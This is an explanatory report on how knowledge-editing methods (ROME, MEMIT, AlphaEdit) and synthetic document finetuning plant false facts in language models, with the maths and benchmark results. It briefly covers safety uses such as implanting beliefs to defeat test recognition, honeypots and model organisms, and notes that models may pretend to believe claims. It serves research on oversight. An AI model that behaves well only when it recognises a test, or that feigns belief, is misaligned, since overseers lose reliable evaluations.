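# How edited and implanted false facts spread, or fail to spread, inside language models

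## What it means for a false fact to spread inside a model

Knowledge editing changes what a trained language model answers about a chosen fact without retraining the model from scratch. Researchers use it to correct or update models, and also to implant deliberate falsehoods, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance or that cakes bake at 450°F. If cakes really did bake at 450°F, other facts would change too. Recipes would read differently, oven manufacturers would choose different presets and bakeries would wear out their equipment sooner. Over several years, researchers have tested whether a model's answers about these related facts change along with the implanted claim, stay as they were, or lead the model to drop the claim.

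### Where a model keeps a fact

A language model takes in a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT, an early family of OpenAI models, reliably completes with "Seattle".

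For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to these numbers, and the model computes its prediction from the final list. The activations differ with every input. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer adds. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same from one conversation to the next. GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has about 1.5 billion weights. The fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle is stored somewhere in the weights, not as a row in a table, and can be seen only when an input makes the model use it. So nobody can simply look up what else depends on that fact.

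Meng and colleagues write a fact as a triple (*s*, *r*, *o*) of subject, relation and object, as in (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, so that Seattle becomes Paris. For the triple itself, the edit succeeds if the model gives the new object, even when the question is reworded, and answers unrelated questions as before. But the edited triple does not include the other facts that follow from it. For example, (Space Needle, located in, Paris) and (Paris, located in, France) together imply that the Space Needle is in France.

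Many claims do not fit the subject-relation-object format well. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had to break longer stories into single sentences before applying a weight edit, and found it hard to keep each sentence short without losing the context that tied it to the others. The cake claim does fit. Its subject is cake baking, its relation is the optimal temperature, and its object changes from 350°F to 450°F.

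There are several ways to get the new object into the model. The simplest is prompting, which puts the claim in the text that the model reads before it answers. The weights do not change, and the effect ends with the conversation. Finetuning is further training on extra text. It shifts the weights so that such text becomes more probable, and the claim then carries over into every later conversation without appearing in the prompt. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains the model on many model-written documents that treat the claim as true. A direct weight edit makes a specific change to the weights, calculated for one fact.

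A model's answers describe a claim differently depending on whether the claim is in its prompt or its weights. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts into the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. When the unmodified model went along with a fact, its answer almost always mentioned where the fact had come from.

### Why researchers plant falsehoods

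False facts make it easier to trace the effects of an edit, because a model that gives a true answer afterward may have learned it long before. Meng and colleagues therefore built a set of counterfactual statements that would not have appeared in the model's original training data, so that if the model gave the false answer, it had to come from the edit. They also wanted to test the theory that a particular set of weights stores a fact, in which case rewriting those weights should rewrite the fact.

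Other reasons come from AI safety. A model may behave well during a test because it has recognised the test. Sutradhar and Roger describe one way around this, which is to implant a false belief, such as that no evaluation is under way. Researchers also build "model organisms", models with a known belief or flaw, for studying or for testing auditing methods. They set up honeypots, staged opportunities for misbehaviour that work only if the model believes they are real. They have also tried replacing dangerous knowledge with plausible errors, so that someone trying to misuse the model gets a wrong answer.

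These uses require a model to apply the false fact as well as repeat it when asked. An evaluator gains nothing if the model answers "this is a real deployment" but otherwise acts as it would in a test. Similarly, a model that gives the wrong reaction temperature in a quiz but the right one in a laboratory plan still contains the dangerous knowledge.

### Three fates of the cake claim

Slocum and colleagues implanted the cake claim as one of their false facts, then asked questions that ranged from closely to distantly related to it. They asked the model to create a webpage with a baking recipe, write code for a smart oven, and answer a question about temperature-related safety in commercial bakery kitchens. They also asked for a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, without mentioning cake temperature. The false fact can affect that estimate only if the model reasons that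 hotter baking shortens oven lifetimes and therefore increases spending.

Researchers say a false fact propagates when it spreads to its consequences. In that case, the recipe gives 450°F as the preheating temperature, the oven code uses 450°F as its cake setting, and the maintenance estimate is based on ovens wearing out early.

The false fact may instead affect only the answer to a direct question. The model gives 450°F when asked for the right temperature, but it still writes 350°F in a recipe and drafts a maintenance budget suited to an ordinary bakery. It continues to use both conflicting temperatures when no question brings them together.

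The model may instead contradict the false claim. In the recipe itself, or when a user challenges the claim, it writes that 450°F is too hot for a cake and goes back to 350°F.

An isolated answer is easy to confuse with a rejected one, because the recipe page can show 350°F in both cases. Only the direct question distinguishes them, since the model with the isolated answer still gives 450°F. A model can also give the false figure after mentioning the true one. In one reasoning trace that Slocum and colleagues print, Qwen3-32B, finetuned on the cake claim, described 350°F as common advice but still gave 450°F.

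The same false fact in the same model can also have different outcomes depending on the question. After being finetuned on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems, but it correctly identified the error when Slocum and colleagues asked it to critique a passage making the claim.

Spread is hard to identify when the training documents already state a claim's consequences. Slocum and colleagues write their documents from a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, and that description can include some of the consequences. One of their sample training texts for the cake claim mentions a dark crust and an even rise within 45 minutes, so a model that later gives 45 minutes as the baking time may only be repeating that text. The maintenance budget is a better test, provided that no training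 document discussed the cost of ovens. But leaving the consequences out of the documents can make the model's answers hard to grade, because a bare claim often does not settle what follows from it. For example, the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law does not settle whether the year changes length or something else keeps it the same. A researcher who has not answered that question cannot mark the model's answer right or wrong.

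### Four senses of "noticing"

Experiments on whether a model "notices" an implanted falsehood measure at least four different things, and their results don't always agree.

A model may recognize that a document is false and still learn from it. Slocum and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to rate the realism of synthetic training documents, and it judged those on most topics to be highly artificial. Finetuning on the same documents still shifted its answers towards the false claims. The researchers suggest that either the model does not assess realism during training, or it does but the assessment has little influence on what it learns. Their results do not show which explanation is correct.

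Once a false claim is in place, researchers can separately test whether the model rejects it under scrutiny. They tell the model that some of its training was false, ask it to find the error in a text, or have a second model argue the other side. The model that critiqued inverse-cube gravity passed this kind of test, yet it had been applying the law to physics problems. A model that can reject a claim when asked may therefore not do so unprompted.

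Researchers can also examine a model's activations. They train a truth probe, a simple classifier, to separate true statements from false ones based on those activations. If a probe can distinguish implanted claims from genuine knowledge, the model represents the two differently, whatever it answers. Slocum and colleagues warn against reading too much into this difference, which doesn't by itself show that the model disbelieves the implanted claims. Their synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and a probe may pick up traces of that wording.

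Last, a model may not act on the claim. This is the easiest sign of noticing to observe, but probably the weakest. If the model writes 350°F in the oven code, it may have detected that the implanted figure is wrong, but it is equally possible that the edit did not affect whatever the model uses to write code. The second case would not be noticing, because the model never assessed the figure.

### What these studies mean by belief

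Most of the experiments define belief by behaviour. When Sutradhar and Roger say that a model believes a fact, they mean that "it behaves as if it does". For the cake claim, that means giving 450°F consistently across recipes, code and estimates, and presenting it as the model's own knowledge. Slocum and colleagues measure belief by degree, which they call belief depth. They ask how far the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its activations resemble those for genuine knowledge. The usual summary figure is a belief rate, the share of scored answers that agree with the false fact.

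Belief rates from different studies are not directly comparable. Slocum and colleagues have another model judge whether each answer better fits the false world or the true one, and leave out ambiguous answers. Sutradhar and Roger count an answer only if the model also does not cite the prompt as its source. The same answers could produce quite different percentages under the two rules.

Is it reasonable to talk about belief at all on such a basis? The best support comes from a study that implanted nothing. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 different requests to a range of models about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some requests called for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. From one group of answers the authors inferred a single number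 *z* between 0 and 1, the supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision their model is

logit Pr(yes | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*), where logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

so that the chance of a "yes" has to move steadily in one direction as the belief grows. For highly capable models the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, and replacing the single number with two brought no detectable improvement. Less capable models were much harder to predict. So for strong models, belief seems to be a useful way of summarising behaviour, at least in settings like these. Whether it remains one for an implanted falsehood is less clear. The model that calculates with inverse-cube gravity and also identifies it as an error does not look like something that one number would describe well.

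A well-known weakness of this definition is that a model pretending to believe something can behave like one that does believe it. Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a false description of the world was true. It scored well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions, but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Such pressure exposes some pretence, but it would not expose a model that had learned to keep pretending. Sutradhar and Roger accept that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that goes along with it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs (2025)* argues that SDF does not remove the problem, because checking whether an implanted belief took hold requires essentially the same methods as checking any other belief, with the same doubts about role-play and about answers that vary with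 context.

Examining a model's internal states gives only limited evidence of what it believes. *Are language models rational? (2024)*, a philosophical paper, grants for the sake of argument that these states represent things, but notes that not every representation is a belief. A belief is defective if it is untrue, whereas other representations, such as imagining a cake baking at 450°F, don't have to be true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) judged that the field still lacked a rigorous account of what makes an internal state belief-like, and proposed their own conditions. In practice, experimenters combine behavioural tests with probes and treat agreement between them as the best evidence available.

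### Absorbed, exposed, or neither

These measurements bear on how a model's facts are connected. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* gives a small example: if training convinces a model that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025, does the model also become more confident that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026?

The facts a model has learned may be tightly connected, with each one supported by many others. A false fact would then either change the related facts to fit it, or conflict with them and leave the model with the information needed to expose it. Alternatively, the model may have learned many answers more or less separately, and these may agree mainly because the text it learned from was consistent. Changing one answer would then leave the rest alone, and a falsehood could persist without spreading or being caught.

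Isolated answers should be rare if the first picture is right and common if the second is. But an isolated answer may also occur because the editing method changed only one of several routes by which the model reaches a fact. The model would then still give the old temperature in the recipe, even if its knowledge is closely connected. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to compare methods that change the weights in very different ways.

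## ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit: overwriting a fact in the weights

Meng and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in 2022. It overwrites a fact by changing a single weight matrix, and two later methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, extend it. ROME's change can be written in one line of algebra, so we can work out which other inputs it will affect.

### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues wanted to know which part, at which token and in which layer, supplies "Seattle" when GPT-2 XL reads "The Space Needle is in downtown". Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times.

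In the first run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers record all its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the tokens of the subject's name, so the model loses much of its information about the subject and will probably get the answer wrong. The third run repeats the noisy one, but the researchers restore one activation from the first run, at a single token and layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carries information the answer depends on. They repeat the third run for every combination of token and layer.

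Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 per cent. Restoring activations raised the probability again in two places, at the end of the prompt in the last layers, as expected so close to the prediction, and at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. Restoring a single activation at that subject token raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. Most of this gain came from the feed-forward modules. Restoring their outputs over ten consecutive layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

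The researchers therefore proposed that feed-forward parts in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add stored information about it, which attention later carries to the end of the prompt. The subject's last token was not always decisive. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" the word "Electric" hardly mattered. Tracing also shows only where information passes through the model, so the researchers had to change the weights at that point to test whether they store the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later questioned how closely causal localisation, such as tracing, relates to editing, and its subtitle refers to "surprising differences" between the two.

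### Choosing a key and a value

The feed-forward part contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the incoming activation into a vector k. The second, W, multiplies k, and the layer adds the result, Wk, to the activation. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which k is a key and Wk is the value stored under it. For the Space Needle, the value would encode the tower's properties, including its city. Changing the city to Paris then requires a key for the Space Needle, a new value, and an updated W that maps the key to that value.

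To get the key, k*, the researchers feed the model short texts made of random words followed by the subject's name. They read off k at the name's last token in each text and average the results, so the key depends less on any one context.

Finding the new value, v*, requires a search because no table translates "Paris" into a vector. The search substitutes a trial vector for the layer's output at that token and adjusts it step by step until the model gives "Paris" a high probability. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. The search doesn't test whether the model also places the Space Needle in France, or whether it gets any other consequence of the move right.

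### The rank-one update

What remains is to change W so that k* gives v*, while disturbing the other stored values as little as possible. If the columns of a matrix K are the keys already in the memory and the columns of V are their values, the task is to minimise ‖W′K − V‖ subject to W′k* = v*. The solution is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

W is the original matrix and W′ is the edited one. v* − Wk* is the difference between the value the researchers want and the value the layer currently gives. C stands for KKᵀ, which records how the entries of keys vary together. Nobody has a list of the keys a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate C, up to scale, from 100,000 keys sampled while the model processes Wikipedia text. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that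 W′k* equals v* exactly. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, which is called a rank-one matrix. On GPT-2 XL, the entire procedure took about two seconds per fact.

The same formula gives the effect on any other key k:

W′k = Wk + a(v* − Wk*), where a = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The number a measures how much k overlaps with the edited key, k*. It equals 1 for k* and 0 for a key with no overlap. The edit shifts the outputs for all keys in the same direction, or in the opposite direction if a is negative, and only the size of the shift varies.

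For example, suppose C and W are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so that every key returns itself before the edit. If k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 2), then v* − Wk* = (−1, 2), and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1).

| Key | Value before | Overlap a | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0, 2) |

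With these numbers, the edit also gives the key (0.6, 0.8) exactly the same value as the edited key, although this change wasn't requested. Suppose (0.6, 0.8) belongs to another Seattle landmark and (0, 1) belongs to a guide to the sights of Paris. The edit then wrongly moves the other landmark to Paris and leaves the guide unchanged, though it should now include the Space Needle. This happens because an edit affects other inputs through the overlap between their keys and the edited key, and none of the vectors in the formula encodes whether one statement follows from another.

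An edit can still change some of a fact's consequences. A question about which country the Space Needle is in contains the same subject, so it produces nearly the same key and retrieves the new value. Later layers may or may not turn that value into "France", since the search for v* rewarded only "Paris". A sentence that states the fact in reverse does not retrieve the new value. Meng and colleagues report that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs its own edit, because the model stores it separately from the version whose subject is the Space Needle.

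### MEMIT: thousands of facts across several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, presented MEMIT, which inserts thousands together. It no longer requires each new key to give its new value exactly. Instead it minimises the total squared error over old and new associations, which leads to

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

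Δ is the change to W. The columns of K₁ are the keys of all the new facts, and R contains the differences between the values the researchers want and those the layer gives now. C₀ is a scaled version of C, and the scale sets the weight of the old associations relative to the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as versions of the same problem, in which ROME imposes the new fact as an equality and MEMIT relaxes the equality to a least-squares fit. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity, the layer edited by MEMIT maps the key (1, 0) to (0.5, 1), halfway between the old value and the new one.

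MEMIT also divides the change among several layers. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion weights, these are layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first finds the activation it needs at layer 8, then edits the layers from lowest to highest, with each supplying a roughly equal share of the change. It recalculates the keys after editing each layer, because each edit alters the input to the layers above.

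### AlphaEdit: protecting a list of keys

MEMIT balances storing new facts against preserving old ones, and after many edits the model's recall of the old ones can get worse. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead allows only weight changes that leave the stored values of chosen old facts unchanged. It collects the keys of those facts, typically from 100,000 subject-relation-object triples drawn at random from Wikipedia, as the columns of a matrix K₀. It then finds the directions orthogonal to all of these keys, called the null space, and constructs a projection matrix P that removes everything else from a proposed change Δ to the weights W. This makes ΔPK₀ = 0, so (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, and each preserved key gives the same value as before, however large the edit. For a series of edits, the method also penalizes changes to the values given by the keys of earlier edits.

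If (0.6, 0.8) in the small example is a preserved key, the projected edit still sends (1, 0) to (0, 2) and now leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, ignoring a term that AlphaEdit includes to keep its updates small. But it moves (0, 1), which ROME's update left unchanged, to (0.75, −0.5). A real layer has far more dimensions, and so more room to avoid such side effects, but the guarantee covers only the preserved keys. Even for those it is approximate, because real keys rarely leave any direction completely unused. Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the preserved keys use it, is at most 0.01.

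The list also doesn't distinguish facts that should change with the edit from facts that should stay the same. If a consequence of the edit depends on a key in K₀, the projection preserves that key's old value. AlphaEdit is meant to stop edits from accidentally changing other facts, and it has no mechanism for updating the facts that should change.

### What CounterFact measures

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 counterfactual records. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. After the edit, the test checks whether the model gives "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara" on the prompt used for the edit and on two rewordings, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in". Ten more prompts are about neighbouring subjects, in this case other organisations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. For these,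 "Ankara" should still be more probable. Meng and colleagues chose neighbours that share the original object because the model represents them similarly, so a linear edit is more likely to spill over onto them through the same overlap of keys as in the worked example.

All three methods have been evaluated with these tests on GPT-J. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which the right object had the higher probability.

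| Edits to GPT-J | Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| One | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| 2,000 in sequence | ROME | 57.5 | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| 2,000 in sequence | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| 2,000 in sequence | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| 10,000 | ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| 10,000 | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

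The first two rows come from the ROME paper, the last two from the MEMIT paper, and the rest from Fang and colleagues. ROME's scores near 50 per cent are what guessing between the two objects would give, so by then the edits had wrecked the model's knowledge of both old and new facts. AlphaEdit protected neighbours much better than MEMIT over 2,000 edits, but its neighbour score on LLaMA3, a newer Meta model with 8 billion weights, still fell from 89.5 to 67.9.

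These were demanding tests of insertion for their time. Ordinary finetuning of GPT-2 XL on one statement also scored 100 per cent on the edited prompt, but kept only 40.4 per cent of neighbours right, against 75.4 for ROME. The edited and reworded prompts test for the new object, and the neighbour prompts test for facts that should stay the same. None of the three scores measures whether the model draws the consequences of an edit, so a model could pass every test and still place Gazi University in Turkey.

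CounterFact's generation prompts come closest to such a question. One asks the model to continue "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by", which a model that had absorbed the edit would complete with places in Glasgow. After an edit moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that its surroundings included "the stunning Loch Lomond". After another edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine. The score for these texts, called consistency, compares their words with those in Wikipedia articles about other subjects that have the new property. It does not check whether any statement follows from the edit, so text full of Scottish place names would score well whether or not the model had inferred anything from it.

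Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the published AlphaEdit code and closely matched its results on edited, reworded and neighbouring prompts, but could not reproduce its consistency score. Fang and colleagues reported that consistency on GPT-J rose from 29.7 to 42.1 after editing, while Suresh and Hariharan found 14.9 before and 15.4 after. They treat the mismatch as an open issue. Their figure for the unedited model is also far lower, so the two teams may have calculated the score differently. For now, the rise in consistency is weak evidence that AlphaEdit's edits carry over into free text.

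### Testing edits under realistic generation

CounterFact compares the probabilities of two objects the tester has chosen, but in ordinary use a model has to produce the answer itself and then stop. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well editing methods work under these more realistic conditions. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and used six editing methods to insert the correct answers to questions a model had got wrong. The editing procedure is the same as for planting falsehoods. On Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat, the six methods averaged 38.5 per cent success, whereas earlier evaluations had reported about 96. ROME reached 58.5 per cent and MEMIT 55.2. Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit.

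The questions themselves explained little of the gap. ROME scored 95.5 per cent on QAEdit when the researchers applied the older style of evaluation to the same model, and its score on CounterFact fell from 99.6 to 83.6 per cent under realistic evaluation. So they changed the older procedure one element at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and the newer Llama-3-8b.

ROME's score started at 98.5 per cent. Placing a task instruction before the question, so that the test prompt no longer matched the edit prompt, lowered it to 93.0. Removing teacher forcing, so that the model had to continue from its own words, lowered it further to 85.1. Teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer while the model predicts each later one, so a model that gets the first word of "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" wrong still receives "Wilhelm" before it predicts the second. Having another model judge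 the whole answer, instead of counting matching tokens, lowered the score to 78.3.

Older tests cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. Letting the model continue until it stopped on its own caused the largest drop, taking ROME's score down to 55.6 per cent. MEMIT's score fell to 52.9 per cent after the same steps. The edited models often gave the inserted answer and then repeated it, changed the subject or added something false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one gave the target answer, "April 1st", then said that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

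Such continuations look more like damage, or like an edit that controls the first few words of an answer but has little influence on the rest, than like the model noticing a false fact and rejecting it. The inserted answers were meant as corrections, and much of the extra text was plain repetition. If half the edits fail once the model has to answer in its own words, some failures to draw a consequence from a new fact may only mean that the edit itself failed. A fair test of propagation has to check first that the model gives the new fact reliably.

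### When edits pile up

This gets harder as edits accumulate. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied repeated single edits to GPT-J and found that neighbour scores declined steadily under both ROME and MEMIT. The model also lost facts that earlier edits had inserted, almost three times as many under ROME as under MEMIT.

Yang and colleagues found a similar decline when they edited 1,000 QAEdit facts one after another and asked for full answers. On Llama-2-7b-chat, ROME had a success rate of 0.1 per cent and MEMIT 0.2 per cent. A form of finetuning restricted to part of the model did best, averaging 40.5 per cent across three models. MEMIT did better when it inserted all 1,000 facts in one batch, as its designers had intended, but no method reached 30 per cent on Llama-3-8b at any batch size tested. The near-zero rates come from making many edits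 in sequence, so they do not show that a single edit has no effect.

AlphaEdit keeps working for more edits, at least by the older measures. In their 2026 reproduction, Suresh and Hariharan edited up to 10,000 facts. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, the limit of the original experiments, and declined after about 5,000. Results were uneven on models that Fang and colleagues had not used. On the small Llama3.2-1B, 2,000 edits brought success on the edited prompt to 91.7 per cent but cut the neighbour score from 85.1 to 60.0. Extensive editing also worsened performance on general language tasks and changed when models refused unsafe requests. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the protection runs out partly because AlphaEdit computes its null space once, from a fixed sample of knowledge, and that space has a limited number of dimensions to hold new facts.

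Their tests of editing success kept the probability comparisons of the original paper, so they don't show how AlphaEdit would perform under the stricter conditions of *The Mirage of Model Editing*. Yang and colleagues deliberately left out "portability", the editing literature's term for whether a model can reason from an edited fact, because they were studying updates, not reasoning. Other researchers tested portability with multi-hop questions, which a model can answer correctly only by combining the edited fact with another one.

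## MQuAKE: using an edited fact in a multi-step question

If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too, even though the edit doesn't mention marriage. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), short for Multi-hop Question Answering for Knowledge Editing, is a benchmark of questions like this.

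### How the questions are built

The researchers started from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. They kept 37 common relations and the fifth of entities with the most links in Wikipedia, then drew chains of two, three or four facts

(*s*₁, *r*₁, *o*₁), …, (*s*ₙ, *r*ₙ, *o*ₙ), where *o*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ₊₁,

so that the object of each fact is the subject of the next. They discarded any chain containing a fact that GPT-J could not recall. ChatGPT then wrote three versions of a question that names only the first subject and asks for the last object.

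To make the counterfactual items, the researchers picked one or more facts in each chain at random, replaced their objects with others that fit the same relation, and followed the changed chain to a new answer. One question is in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The real chain runs from Andrew Stanton to Pixar to Emeryville, California. One edit makes James Watt the creator. Wikidata lists the University of Glasgow as Watt's employer, and a second edit puts that university's headquarters in Beijing, so the correct answer becomes Beijing. The model has to supply Watt's employer from its own knowledge, and the researchers checked that GPT-J could recall such unedited facts too.

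The counterfactual set, MQuAKE-CF, has 9,218 items, of which 4,879 need two facts, 2,535 need three and 1,804 need four. Most experiments use a subset of 3,000. A separate set, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 items based on real changes. The researchers compared copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023 and selected six relations, such as head of government, where the differences probably reflected changes in the world and not just in the database's format. Each MQuAKE-T item has one edit.

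An item counts as correct if the model gives the new answer to any of its three questions. With this lenient rule, one awkwardly worded question can't make an item count as wrong. The researchers also record how often the model recalls each edited fact on its own, and for how many items it recalls every fact in the chain.

### The Pearlman question

*RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives this example of a two-step question: "What is the capital of the country to which Lou Pearlman belonged?" Pearlman was an American music manager, so the true answer is Washington, D.C. One edit makes him a citizen of India, and the other makes Taloga, a small town in Oklahoma, the capital of India. After both edits, the answer should be Taloga.

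Suppose the two edits work only when the model is asked about each fact separately. It answers "India" when asked about Pearlman's citizenship and "Taloga" when asked for India's capital. Its answer to the combined question depends on whether it uses the original or the edited version of each fact.

| Pearlman's country | Capital the model looks up | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| United States (old) | that of the United States | Washington, D.C. |
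| India (edited) | that of India, old version | New Delhi |
| India (edited) | that of India, edited version | Taloga |

MQuAKE counts only Taloga as correct. New Delhi would show that the citizenship edit had affected the answer and the capital edit had not, but it scores the same as Washington, D.C. A model that answers Washington, D.C. may not have identified India as the country, so its answer doesn't show whether the edit to India's capital worked.

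### Results on the models of 2023

Zhong, Wu and colleagues tested four ways of changing the weights. ROME and MEMIT are the direct edits described above. Finetuning here means training a single layer further on the new statement, with a limit on how far the weights may move. MEND uses a second neural network, trained in advance, to turn an ordinary finetuning step into a more targeted change. The table gives percentages for GPT-J on the 3,000 counterfactual items, with each item's edits made separately. The figures come from the paper's current edition, which includes a September 2024 correction to the subset.

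| Method | Edited fact alone | Every fact in the chain | Multi-step question | Multi-step, reasoning written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Finetuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After MEMIT's edits, GPT-J could recall every fact needed for 91.3 per cent of the items, but it answered only 7.0 per cent of the multi-step questions correctly. The fair baseline is its 40.5 per cent accuracy before editing, since it did not reliably combine even true facts that it could recall individually. Vicuna-7B, a finetuned version of Meta's LLaMA from 2023, showed the same pattern. ROME's edits succeeded for 99.7 per cent of single facts, but multi-step accuracy fell from 30.2 per cent to 6.9. Zhong, Wu and colleagues concluded that the methods were hard-coding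 new answers into the model instead of integrating them with its existing knowledge.

The last column supports a milder reading. Its prompts include worked examples that state each intermediate fact before giving the answer. These examples made no real difference to the unedited model's score, but they raised ROME's from 7.4 to 19.9 per cent, and most of the gain seems to be on the short chains.

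| GPT-J, reasoning written out | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 39.5 | 31.1 | 52.4 |
| ROME | 37.3 | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| MEMIT | 23.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 |

On two-fact questions, the ROME-edited model did almost as well as the unedited one. The gap was also much smaller on items with one edit, where the ROME-edited model scored 23.7 per cent against the unedited model's 29.1, than on items with four edits, where it scored 5.0 against 53.9.

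Writing the steps out probably helps because it turns one hard question into several easy ones. Once the model has written "India", it only has to complete a sentence about India's capital, which is close to the sentence the editor trained on. If it answers at once, it has to work out "India" internally. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* that models then tend to look up the next fact in deeper layers than they use for a direct question. The edit's position in the chain therefore also matters, and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores edits to the first and second fact separately.

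The unedited model's scores may also overstate how well it combines facts. It did best on the longest chains, which is odd if it was working through them. The paper's three sample questions with four facts have the answers Asia, English and Washington, D.C., all of which a model could guess from the general subject of the question. Its training text might also have mentioned WALL-E and Emeryville together often enough for it to link them without using the fact about Pixar. An edit makes such shortcuts give the wrong answer, so part of the fall from 40.5 per cent may come from losing them rather than from failing to combine facts that the model had combined before.

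Real changes to facts were no easier than invented ones. On MQuAKE-T, ROME and MEMIT inserted every individual fact successfully, but the edited models answered only 0.3 per cent of the multi-step questions correctly. The unedited GPT-J scored 34.3 per cent, with outdated answers counted as correct. When the edited models wrote out their reasoning, scores rose to 11.3 per cent for ROME and 4.8 for MEMIT. MEND did much better, scoring 16.0 per cent without written reasoning and 38.2 with it. MQuAKE suggests that MEND may happen to suit relations such as head of state, which this set uses heavily.

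Making many edits at once lowered the scores further. With written-out reasoning, MEMIT's score on the counterfactual items fell from 11.8 per cent to 5.4 when it inserted the edits for all 3,000 items together. On MQuAKE-T, MEND's score fell from 38.2 per cent to 4.6 with all 1,868 edits in place, and MEMIT's fell to zero.

These figures come from small models and editing methods that were current in 2023. *ACE* (2025) reports higher figures, also on 3,000 MQuAKE items and with worked examples in the prompt.

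| Method | GPT-J, one edit | GPT-J, four edits | Qwen3-8B, one edit | Qwen3-8B, four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 4.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 44.5 | 5.1 | 35.1 | 7.1 |
| MEMIT | 64.3 | 8.2 | 29.8 | 4.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 47.2 | 29.0 | 54.6 | 27.3 |

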